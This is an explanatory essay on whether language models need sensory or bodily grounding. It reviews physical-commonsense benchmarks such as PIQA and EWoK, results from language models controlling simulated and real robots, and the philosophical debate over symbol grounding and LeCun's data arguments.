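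Pan and colleagues predict that letting models keep notes would raise the average viewpoint score from about 14 percent to between 35 and 50 percent, while recall scores would change by no more than 5 points. They also plan to give people notes. That half of the experiment may be more informative, because if people with pencil and paper still scored zero on the viewpoint questions, the questions would be flawed.

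## Physical commonsense and the control of bodies

Physical commonsense is everyday knowledge about objects, materials and actions, for example that a dropped glass breaks or that a sponge soaks up water. Infants start acquiring it before they can talk. Researchers have mostly used written questions to test language models for this knowledge, but since at least 2022 they have also connected models to robots, where the knowledge has to guide action.

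### Properties, uses and the link between them

*Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019) divides the subject into objects' properties, their uses, and the link between the two. Properties are what an object is like, such as edible or squishy. Uses, which psychologists call affordances, are what people do with it, such as wearing boots or lacing them up. The link lets people infer one from the other. An object that shattered on the floor was rigid, and one that someone plugged in runs on electricity. The researchers expected this link to be hard to learn from text, because hardly anyone would write that a house you can walk into must be bigger than you are.

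Paid annotators judged whether each of 50 properties applied to each of 514 named objects. They did the same for 1,024 objects in photographs, and also picked the actions that came to mind for each. Forbes and colleagues turned these judgments into yes-or-no questions, trained several models on some of the objects and tested them on others. For comparison, an expert answered 50 randomly chosen questions of each kind. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect and both wrong yes answers and wrong no answers lower the score.

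| Question | Coin flip | GloVe | BERT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this named object have this property? | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| The same, for objects annotators saw in photographs | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Do people do this with this object? | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Does something people do this with have this property? | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

BERT did well at identifying objects' properties and uses but badly at linking the two, and Forbes and colleagues conclude that models learn only associations that people explicitly write down. The results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the human expert did hardly better than BERT on the link. The correct answers were based on particular objects in photographs that neither the expert nor the models could see, so anyone asked whether a thing that people pick up is squishy could only guess.

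Forbes and colleagues emphasize a different average, one that weights every action or property equally. On that measure the expert scored 0.65 for actions and 0.67 for properties, at least about twice BERT's scores. But 50 questions spread over 50 properties may leave only about one per property, so the expert's average is very uncertain.

BERT linked actions best with functional properties, such as being used for cooking, and generally did worse with perceptual ones, such as being smooth. It did no better with words that are common in text than with rare ones. Forbes and colleagues take this as a sign that only new designs, not more data, can give models this skill. But comparing words within a single small model can't show what a larger model would learn from more text.

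### Two ways to do a household task

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) tests practical knowledge with about 21,000 items, each with a goal and two proposed ways to reach it. For making an outdoor pillow, for example, the options are to blow into a trash bag or a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. For finding something lost on the carpet, they are to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with a hair net or with a solid seal.

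The item writers took inspiration from Instructables, a website with instructions for crafts, cooking and repairs. For each item, they wrote a correct solution and then a similar one that wouldn't work. In about 60 percent of the items, the two differ by only one or two words. Bisk and colleagues then removed items that simple classifiers could answer from BERT's representations, so that models couldn't pick the right answer from the style of writing.

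They trained three text-only models on the task and tested them on new items. RoBERTa got 77.1 percent right, the original GPT 69.2 percent and BERT 66.8 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. BERT probably came last because the researchers had used it to decide which items to remove. On the validation items, the majority vote of people who had already done well on a qualifying test was right 94.9 percent of the time. RoBERTa scored 79.2 percent on the same items, so the fairest estimate of the gap is about 16 points.

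RoBERTa's accuracy depended on which word distinguished the two solutions: 90 percent for "spoon", 75 percent for "water" and 66 percent for "freeze". Water has many more uses than a spoon, and replacing it with milk or alcohol may make no difference or may ruin the result. For "before", "after", "top" and "bottom", accuracy was close to chance. For instance, RoBERTa chose the wrong way to remove a strawberry's stem with a straw, which should be pushed through from the bottom.

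### Recalled advice and unusual uses

A model can answer many of these items correctly by recalling advice. Stretching a thin fabric over a vacuum cleaner's hose is a common household tip, so a model that has read it can recognize the familiar version without representing the fact that air passes through a net but not through a seal. RoBERTa also preferred paper liners to grease and flour for protecting a muffin pan, the kind of answer it could have read many times.

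Recall helps less when an object is used in an unusual way. In one item, the goal is to add feet to a coaster, and the correct solution is to cut four slices from a glue stick and glue them on. RoBERTa instead chose to put a board under the coaster and secure it with zip ties and a glue gun. Bisk and colleagues point out that people can picture the slices in place and see that they would work. Someone could also work this out from facts that are easy to find in writing, such as that a glue stick is a cylinder and soft enough to cut into equal slices. RoBERTa failed to infer from such properties a use it had probably never read about. Forbes and colleagues tried to measure this link between properties and uses.

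Later models may have read instructions for the unusual uses in PIQA, though, because many of its ideas started on a public website. A cleaner test would describe an invented material, such as one that softens in cold water and hardens in warm water, and have the model choose which of two jobs it suits.

Bisk and colleagues built PIQA partly to support their view that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. They add that a model might match people after heavy training on similar text, but that this would miss the point. That objection is reasonable if the high score comes from recall. But if no high score could count against their view, low scores can't count for much in its favor. RoBERTa's mistakes are also weak evidence about what text can teach, because it is about 200 times smaller than the largest Llama-2.

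### Social, physical and spatial knowledge compared

*Elements of World Knowledge*, or EWoK, makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one version and right in the other. The sentence "The piano is right of Ali" fits only if Ali turned left, and the sentence that puts the piano on the left fits only if Ali turned right. A model gets half a point for each sentence that it gives a higher probability after the matching turn than after the other turn. Having read either sentence before doesn't help, because each is right in one version and wrong in the other.

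Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, tested 20 text-only models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters on 4,374 such items in 11 domains. The best model, a 40-billion-parameter version of Falcon, scored 0.80, compared with 0.95 for people and 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the easiest and hardest domains for the models.

| Domain | Sample inference | Average model | Best model | People |
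|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | If someone is being rude to you, they are insulting you | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Spatial relations | If the cup is left of the bowl, the bowl is right of the cup | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Physical relations, such as which of two objects is bigger, were the second-hardest domain. Motion, such as whether an object is rolling or sliding if a speck on it doesn't rotate, was easier. Phi-1.5, one of the smallest models, scored higher on motion than all the other models and even people. That domain has only 75 items, so its lead over people could be due to chance.

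Reporting bias is a more likely reason than lack of experience for the models' better results on social items, since people constantly write about who helped or offended whom and rarely mention which side of them the furniture is on. Lack of experience can't by itself explain the difference, because the models have no more experience of being insulted than of walking around a piano. Some spatial items also require a change of viewpoint, which was the hardest part of the tests with simulated houses. Many people also wrongly accepted that a bakery north of someone is south of them once they turn around.

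The answer to an item should not depend on which objects and names it uses. Yet when Ivanova and colleagues swapped these for others, the overall scores of two models varied by as much as 0.07, compared with 0.02 for people. So at least some models rely partly on the particular words. The program that generates the items can also replace objects with nonsense words such as "florp", which would leave a model very little to recall.

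Nearly all the models did worse when asked to rate each combination or choose between two situations than when the researchers compared the models' probabilities directly. As with the model that rated "lemon" as almost tasteless, a wrong answer can reflect trouble with the task rather than a lack of knowledge.

### What text contains about movement

Controlling a body is a hard test of knowledge learned from text, because people rarely describe force and movement in detail. A recipe writer tells the cook to crack an egg, but not how hard to hit it or how to move the wrist. This lack of detail may also be why many language models are worse at rating how much a word involves the hands or feet than at rating how pleasant it is.

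Text does contain one kind of detailed information about movement, the mathematics and code that engineers use to control machines. For example, a pole standing on a motor tips over unless the motor corrects it. A standard rule sets the motor's push to −(a × lean + b × falling speed). If a is 20, b is 4, and the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right while falling at 0.2 radians per second, the push is −(2 + 0.8) = −2.8, or 2.8 units to the left. A model that has read about this rule can write it as a short program and find good values for a and b by trial. The program then makes the corrections hundreds of times a second without further input from the model.

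*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of connecting language models to robots, most of them simulated. A model could set the motors' forces at every step, write a program like the one above, or train a separate network by trial and error. It could also give commands such as "walk forward" to a ready-made controller that turns them into coordinated joint movements. Berman and colleagues worked at Anthropic and tested its models from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos Preview, along with some from other companies.

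The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints themselves. None of them got the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, to stand up from the floor even once. With a robot arm, which can't fall over, the best model finished 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, when it chose every gripper movement based on pictures. These results overstate what the models could do in real time, because the simulator paused while they generated commands. Keeping a legged robot upright would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one.

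Several models did better when they wrote programs, and these programs kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. When given a ready-made controller, models could steer the same robot through simple surroundings. A robot's performance therefore depends heavily on which parts of the job the language model does.

Berman and colleagues also invented a pinball game, so that no model could have read how to play it. The player must keep a ball in the air by bouncing it gently off a set of flippers. Every model did badly when it controlled the flippers directly, but newer Claude models did better than older ones when they wrote a program to control them. In this game and the pole-balancing task, old and new models did about equally well on their first attempts, but the newer ones improved more on later ones. Their progress therefore seems to come less from knowing more about movement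 in advance than from learning faster from their mistakes.

### The humanoid test of November 2026

More recent models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated G1 robot with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked through a coding agent, software that let them write and run programs. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

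OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. The results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without moving a package | Every model succeeded every time |
| Play a given melody on a toy piano | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, and most models usually did |
| Add a number on an abacus | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time |
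| Fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time |
| Put a dish in the dishwasher | 5 successes in 90 attempts by all models |
| Put laundry in the washing machine | No model got a single item in |

GPT-6.2 Astra had 40 of its 61 successes on the first four tasks. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six, which also include watering plants, pouring water through a coffee filter and playing a winning chess move. The piano and abacus tasks suit a language model well because much of the difficulty is in working out which keys to press or which beads to move.

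Artificial Analysis describes the models as directly controlling the humanoid. The walking is less impressive if a ready-made controller kept the robot upright. In July, no model that Berman and colleagues tested could make a G1 stand up without such a controller. Models have improved since then, but if each one had to balance the robot itself, we would expect the robot to fall at least occasionally with the weaker models. A ready-made walking controller would explain the perfect scores. In that case, the scores show that models can steer a humanoid, but not that they can work out how to make it walk.

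In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Caltech connected GPT Astra to a real G1 robot through a library of skills, such as walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. The language model decided what to do and in what order, remembered where things were and changed its plan when a step failed, while the skills produced the movements. In a kitchen it had not seen before, the system gathered up coffee bags and threw out cartons of spoiled milk and juice.

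### Robot arms and soft objects

Language models now control robot arms in more detail than they did in 2022. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the robotics writer Williams (2026) contrasts GPT-6 Astra with SayCan, a Google system from that year. SayCan's language model could break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps, such as finding a rag, but other software had to carry them out. Google researchers later trained a model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output the gripper's movements itself. GPT-6 Astra can also specify exact gripper positions, although it is a general-purpose model. It pauses for seconds between movements, which makes it too slow for most practical work.

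Progress has been fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model was the first to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models hold the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of models designed for robots.

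Cloth is difficult for robots in general because it changes shape whenever something touches it. The laundry failures may also be partly due to how little people write about handling cloth, but the T-shirt result shows that a general-purpose model can sometimes manage it.

### How far the robot results concern text

The robot results can't show that text is enough to control a body, because the leading models are multimodal and the humanoid test depended on a camera. The models also learned something by acting, though only in a simulator and for five attempts per task.

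*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot using either camera images or text descriptions, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of vision. When the model controlled the arms using camera images, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at the harder of two tests, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When it chose from ready-made motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts at the simpler test. The model's options changed along with its information, and the ready-made motions may have been too crude for the job. The model had also been trained on images, so even the text condition did not test a model trained only on text.

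The robot results count against the idea that a model must develop with a body of its own before it can control one. Berman and colleagues describe a chat model "with no robotics training" that can sometimes pick up a plate and put it on a stove. The case is less clear for GPT-6.2 Astra, because any recordings of robots in its training data would have taught it something about movement more directly than prose does.

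Text-only models could take some of these tests without pictures. In the pole-balancing task, a controller needs little more than a few numbers, such as the pole's angle and speed, which can be given as text. Researchers could test a text-only model and a multimodal one of similar size and training, first having each model choose every push itself and then letting it write a program to control the pole. If the text-only model matched the multimodal one only when it could write a program, that would suggest that it had learned the engineering from text but not how to respond from moment to moment.

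## Whether these findings remove the need for animal-style grounding

The claim that a machine needs grounding can mean that its words have no meaning without it, that the machine will fail at things people and animals can do, or that it will need far too much data to learn. These claims need different evidence. A test score can show that a model is competent, but not that its words mean anything or that reading trillions of words was an efficient way to learn. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) separates several problems called "symbol grounding" and argues that not all of them deserve attention.

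### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition would lead to more symbols you couldn't read. Harnad thought that someone who already had a language might manage it, as codebreakers sometimes do, but that nobody could learn a first language this way. He proposed connecting basic words to the senses and building the rest from descriptions. A child who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then recognize one at first sight.

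Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he hoped neural networks would help solve the grounding problem. They argue that language models face a similar problem, even though the models compute with lists of numbers.

In Harnad's solution, a learner who has directly grounded as few as 1,000 words could in principle learn all the others in a dictionary from their definitions (*Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*). Training text also contains much more than definitions. Karkada and colleagues, for example, recovered the order of the months using only their links with other words. A reader with only symbols could therefore work out a good deal about how things are arranged, but could not identify those things in the world.

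In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, it can only offer vague praise because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. When a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

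Part of this argument is true by definition. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, and intentions aren't in the text. But they also predict that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and this prediction has held up less well. They reason that people always have something new to say, so the octopus would have to memorize endless pairs of messages and replies. But text-only models do more than memorize. A small network trained on taxi directions could find routes for new trips, and GPT-3 could still name some compass directions after researchers rotated them all.

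GPT-2's useless answer is also weak evidence, because GPT-2 was a small model. The octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas a language model has read what people write about bears, sticks and rope. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant. That seems right for identifying a coconut, but not for giving advice on a catapult.

In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They call it patently unfair to ask this model how many dogs in a picture are jumping, since its training data doesn't show what the words refer to. Balestriero and LeCun matched unpaired captions and photographs, and their match usually put new pictures in the right broad category. Counting jumping dogs is hard, but this result shows that such data can be enough to connect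 some words with what they refer to.

Bender and Koller make the same argument about computer code. A model that has read all the Java programs on GitHub, but has no record of what they do when they run, should be unable to execute one. They concede that programmers also publish tests stating what a program should output, which they count as partial grounding. Xie and Alanwar cite a formal result by Merrill and colleagues showing that such statements can be enough to imitate an understanding of a language if each expression always has the same value, but that the task can become impossible to compute if values depend on context.

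By this standard, the coordinates and color codes in ordinary training text also count as partial grounding. Bender and Koller may be right about training on pure form, but large language models are all trained on text that includes this partial grounding.

### What makes a word refer

Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist, argues that models can probably learn reference from raw text. As Xie and Alanwar summarize his argument, higher-order patterns in which words occur together are stable across languages and kinds of data. If words and pictures form the same shape, aligning the two shapes shows which word goes with which picture.

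Matching by shape works only if the shape is irregular. If colors were evenly spaced around a wheel, a match could look perfect even with every color shifted by one place. Real colors are unevenly spaced, which helps, and the layout of the continents can be matched in only one way, apart from its mirror image. But even a perfect match might not amount to reference, since a map in a fantasy novel could happen to fit a real island without being about it.

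Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill avoid this problem by arguing that much of meaning lies in the relations themselves. On their view, a model that represents orange as between red and yellow has part of the meaning of "orange". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly suggests that meanings may be grounded in other symbols.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think reference matters, but that a model can have it without a body. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system acquired the state for that purpose, through evolution or learning. A model's activations for "Paris" carry information about Paris through the people who wrote about it, and training kept those activations because they helped with prediction. The second condition is easier to dispute, because next-word prediction rewards a model for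 matching what people write, which isn't always true. It is therefore debatable whether training selected the activations for tracking Paris or for tracking sentences about Paris.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this whole approach in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them.

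If they are right, adding a camera wouldn't help unless it somehow gave the model intentions. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* makes a related objection to a robot that learns to communicate by interacting with its surroundings. It argues that the robot is still purely syntactic, like a program without a body, because its programmers decided what counts as success. These objections are reasons to doubt that machines mean anything, but not to think that a body would help.

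The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 that thought doesn't require senses, and that a being that had never sensed anything could still think about mathematics, for example. If he is right, a model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think. But his argument doesn't show that language models do think, or that a being without senses could learn much about the physical world.

### How much of the world reaches the page

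Text might contain too little information for a model to become competent, whatever the model's words mean. The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), Browning and LeCun argued that language can convey only limited information. It is good for naming separate objects and stating how they are related, but poor for describing an irregular shape or the movements needed to surf a wave. Pictures, recordings and practiced skill hold such information better. People can understand short, ambiguous sentences because they already share an understanding of the world. A model that has only the sentences gets a shallow version of this understanding, and Browning and LeCun think that more training on language will not deepen it.

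There is good evidence that thinking doesn't depend on language. Xie and Alanwar note that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other people's minds. But this doesn't rule out learning from language what other people worked out without it.

Browning and LeCun also conclude too quickly that a trillion sentences convey little because one sentence does. Hardly any newspaper article describes the layout of the United States, yet Louwerse and Zwaan recovered a rough map from the words that appeared with each city. Some of the limits the essay describes were temporary, such as models having a memory of about a paragraph. Its examples of skilled movement are stronger, because these skills are hard to describe even in a very long text.

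Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took the opposite view the day after GPT-4 came out. In an interview published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and said a network that predicts text well learns some representation of the process that produced it. A projection is like a shadow. A tin can casts a round shadow from one angle and a rectangular one from another, and someone with enough shadows can work out the can's shape but not its color.

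The argument therefore depends on which properties of the world affect what people write. The seasons often do, while the force needed to crack an egg almost never does. Writers' interests and habits also shape text, so even a model that learned perfectly how text is produced would still have to separate facts about bananas from facts about the people who write about them.

Xie and Alanwar instead treat a word as an index into a codebook, a lookup table that a community shares. A listener who hears "car" looks up the entry for it, but the content of that entry, a box on four wheels, is in the listener and came from the senses. Text contains the indices and the relations among them. A text-only model can therefore learn which entries are alike and how they combine, but it has to infer their content from neighboring entries.

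This fits what people born blind know about color, but the line between relations and content is hard to draw. GPT-3's similarity ratings reflected how alike two notes an octave apart sound, which might seem like something only a listener could know. The content also differs from person to person. Xie and Alanwar cite research that found 5 to 13 distinct meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed the others shared theirs. If people can talk about penguins despite these differences, a model that lacks the content may lose little in conversation, though it would lose more in a task such as finding a penguin.

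### The bytes a child sees

LeCun (2024) supports his view of language with a calculation in a lecture slide, comparing a language model's training text with what a child has seen by the age of four. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and has about 2 million optic nerve fibers. In a 2026 interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he gave the same waking hours and number of fibers but a lower data rate per fiber and more text.

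| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second per fiber | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes the child has seen | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bytes of training text | 2 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Child's bytes divided by text | about 58 | about 1 |

The new numbers no longer support the original point that a child has seen far more data than a language model has read. The lower rate is probably more accurate. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for a human retina, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig cells. With a million fibers per eye, that is about 1.25 bytes per second per fiber.

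Neither ratio means much unless a byte of vision is worth about as much as a byte of text. At the 2026 rate, every waking hour counts as 7.2 billion bytes, equivalent to well over a billion words, even if the child spends it looking at a ceiling. Lex Fridman raised this problem with LeCun on his podcast in 2024, suggesting that language is already highly compressed (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). LeCun replied that an environment is much richer than anything language can express, which may be true, but counting bytes doesn't show it.

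People born blind are a better test of the argument. Estimates from the 1980s, which Xie and Alanwar also cite, put vision at 10 million bits per second, touch at 1 million, and hearing and smell at 100,000 each. By these estimates, a blind child gets only about a tenth as much sensory data as a sighted one, but the child's understanding isn't reduced in proportion.

Language models also show that what the data is about matters more than how many bytes it contains. Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens, which is 4 to 8 trillion bytes, depending on the number of bytes per token. That is less than a tenth of the child's total, yet the model learned roughly where tens of thousands of places are, which no four-year-old knows. The child's data instead taught physical skills such as catching a ball.

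LeCun has a better argument, which is about the kind of data. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports him saying that video is redundant but full of information about how the world works, and that children learn about gravity and motion from it without any labels. This argument doesn't depend on the child having seen more bytes than the model has read.

### LeCun's claims of 2025 and 2026

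LeCun has continued to argue that language models are a dead end. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that scaling them up won't be enough to reach human-level AI. According to the description of a December 2025 podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, not a human. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" because almost none of them can predict what their actions will do.

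By November, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in most of its attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, so "completely helpless" is no longer accurate. One of LeCun's favorite examples has held up better. He told Fridman in 2024 that any ten-year-old can learn to fill a dishwasher in one go, and the models in the humanoid test rarely put in even one dish.

The leading models also learned from images, so none of this tests his narrower claim that training on text alone won't lead to human-level AI, and a lack of images can't explain their trouble with dishes.

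LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics. He told Gamble that reasoning in these fields essentially consists of manipulating symbols. This exception extends to some physical problems. Several of the models that Berman and colleagues tested controlled robots better by writing programs than by moving the joints directly. If a physical problem can be turned into equations or code, skill with symbols may help a great deal in solving it.

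LeCun doesn't insist on a physical body, either. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that a simulated one would do. His company, AMI Labs, trains models on video, and The Next Web reports his claim that they can already detect impossible events. A network trained on recordings has perceptual data, but it lacks animal-style grounding because it doesn't choose where to look or act on what it sees. If such training is enough for general intelligence, a machine doesn't have to develop as an animal does.

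In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that he is aiming for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, and that even human intelligence is specialized, not general. His goal requires a machine to have an animal's abilities. But if intelligence comes in different specialized forms, it is less clear why a machine that is good at science or law would need those abilities first.

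### Borrowing other people's grounding

The success of text-only models is compatible with the view that knowledge of the physical world comes through the senses. People felt the cold, traveled between cities and noticed that notes an octave apart sound alike, and then they wrote about it. A model trained on their writing acquires some of what they learned without having had the same experiences.

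These findings undercut the claim that every machine must first perceive and act like an animal. Text-only models learned the months, the rough positions of cities and the similarity of colors without a body, although people learned these things through theirs. The claim could still be true of general intelligence as a whole if some essential part of it can't be passed on in writing. But its defenders would have to say which part, and why a machine couldn't get it from a camera, a simulation or a separate controller.

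A model trained only on text still depends on the bodies of the people who wrote that text. These results therefore can't show whether intelligence could have developed in a world where nothing had ever perceived anything, but a machine built today doesn't have to start in such a world. Animals don't start from nothing either. A foal can walk within hours of birth because evolution shaped its nervous system over millions of years, so much of its skill comes from its ancestors' encounters with the ground rather than its own.

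A more serious problem is that a model trained only on text inherits the mistakes and omissions in that text. If a chart leaves out a rock, a sailor who never looks at the water won't know the rock is there. The model can compare sources, but to check them all against the world it needs some contact with the world, which could be very unlike an animal's. For example, it could suggest a measurement, have a person or instrument carry it out, and read the result as a number.

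### Unwritten facts, movement and learning from little data

Nobody can write down the result of an experiment that hasn't happened yet. LeCun describes how babies of about eight months drop toys from a high chair and watch them fall, and how a helium balloon fascinates slightly older babies because it breaks the rule they have just learned. He suggests that curiosity means trying the actions whose results are hardest to predict. A model can't do this while it learns from a fixed collection of text, but it can later if it has access to software or instruments. Newer Claude models, for example, improved at an invented pinball game over repeated attempts. A machine meant to discover things therefore needs a way to test its ideas, but text can report many of the results.

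Skilled movement is harder to learn from text, because nobody has written down every adjustment their fingers make when they fold a shirt. Some system has to learn these adjustments by moving or from recordings of movement. The language model can instead call on ready-made skills, as GPT Astra did in a real kitchen. This works as long as someone has already built the right skill, but it is unclear how well a machine could learn a new one this way.

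People learn from far fewer words than language models do, and the argument that grounding makes learning more efficient starts from this gap. Xie and Alanwar report that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. Llama-2 was trained on about 1.5 trillion, roughly 4,000 to 50,000 times as many. Sutskever, who was optimistic about text in 2023, has since said in *Ilya Sutskever* (Dwarkesh Podcast) that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". This is consistent with his earlier view, because text can contain the information even if current models are slow to extract it.

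Children born blind, like sighted children, learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a model reads, so seeing what words are about may not explain why children need fewer words. In *More Than Seeing*, adding visual content to a model's training barely changed how well it predicted ordinary text. Other possible explanations include what evolution has built into the brain and people's responses to the child.

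Bender and Koller cite a study that supports the last explanation. Infants growing up with English learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not from Mandarin television. Bender and Koller use this to argue that people don't learn language from form alone. But the television gave the infants pictures and sound, so a lack of perceptual data doesn't explain why they didn't learn the sounds from it. They lacked someone who responded to them, which a text-only model could have in conversation with people.

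Comparisons of learning speed also depend on when you start counting. LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. That teenager has already spent 17 years seeing, moving and riding in cars, and those years are more like a model's training than its practice on a new task. After training, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only a few practice attempts to play a melody on a toy piano with a robot's fingers.
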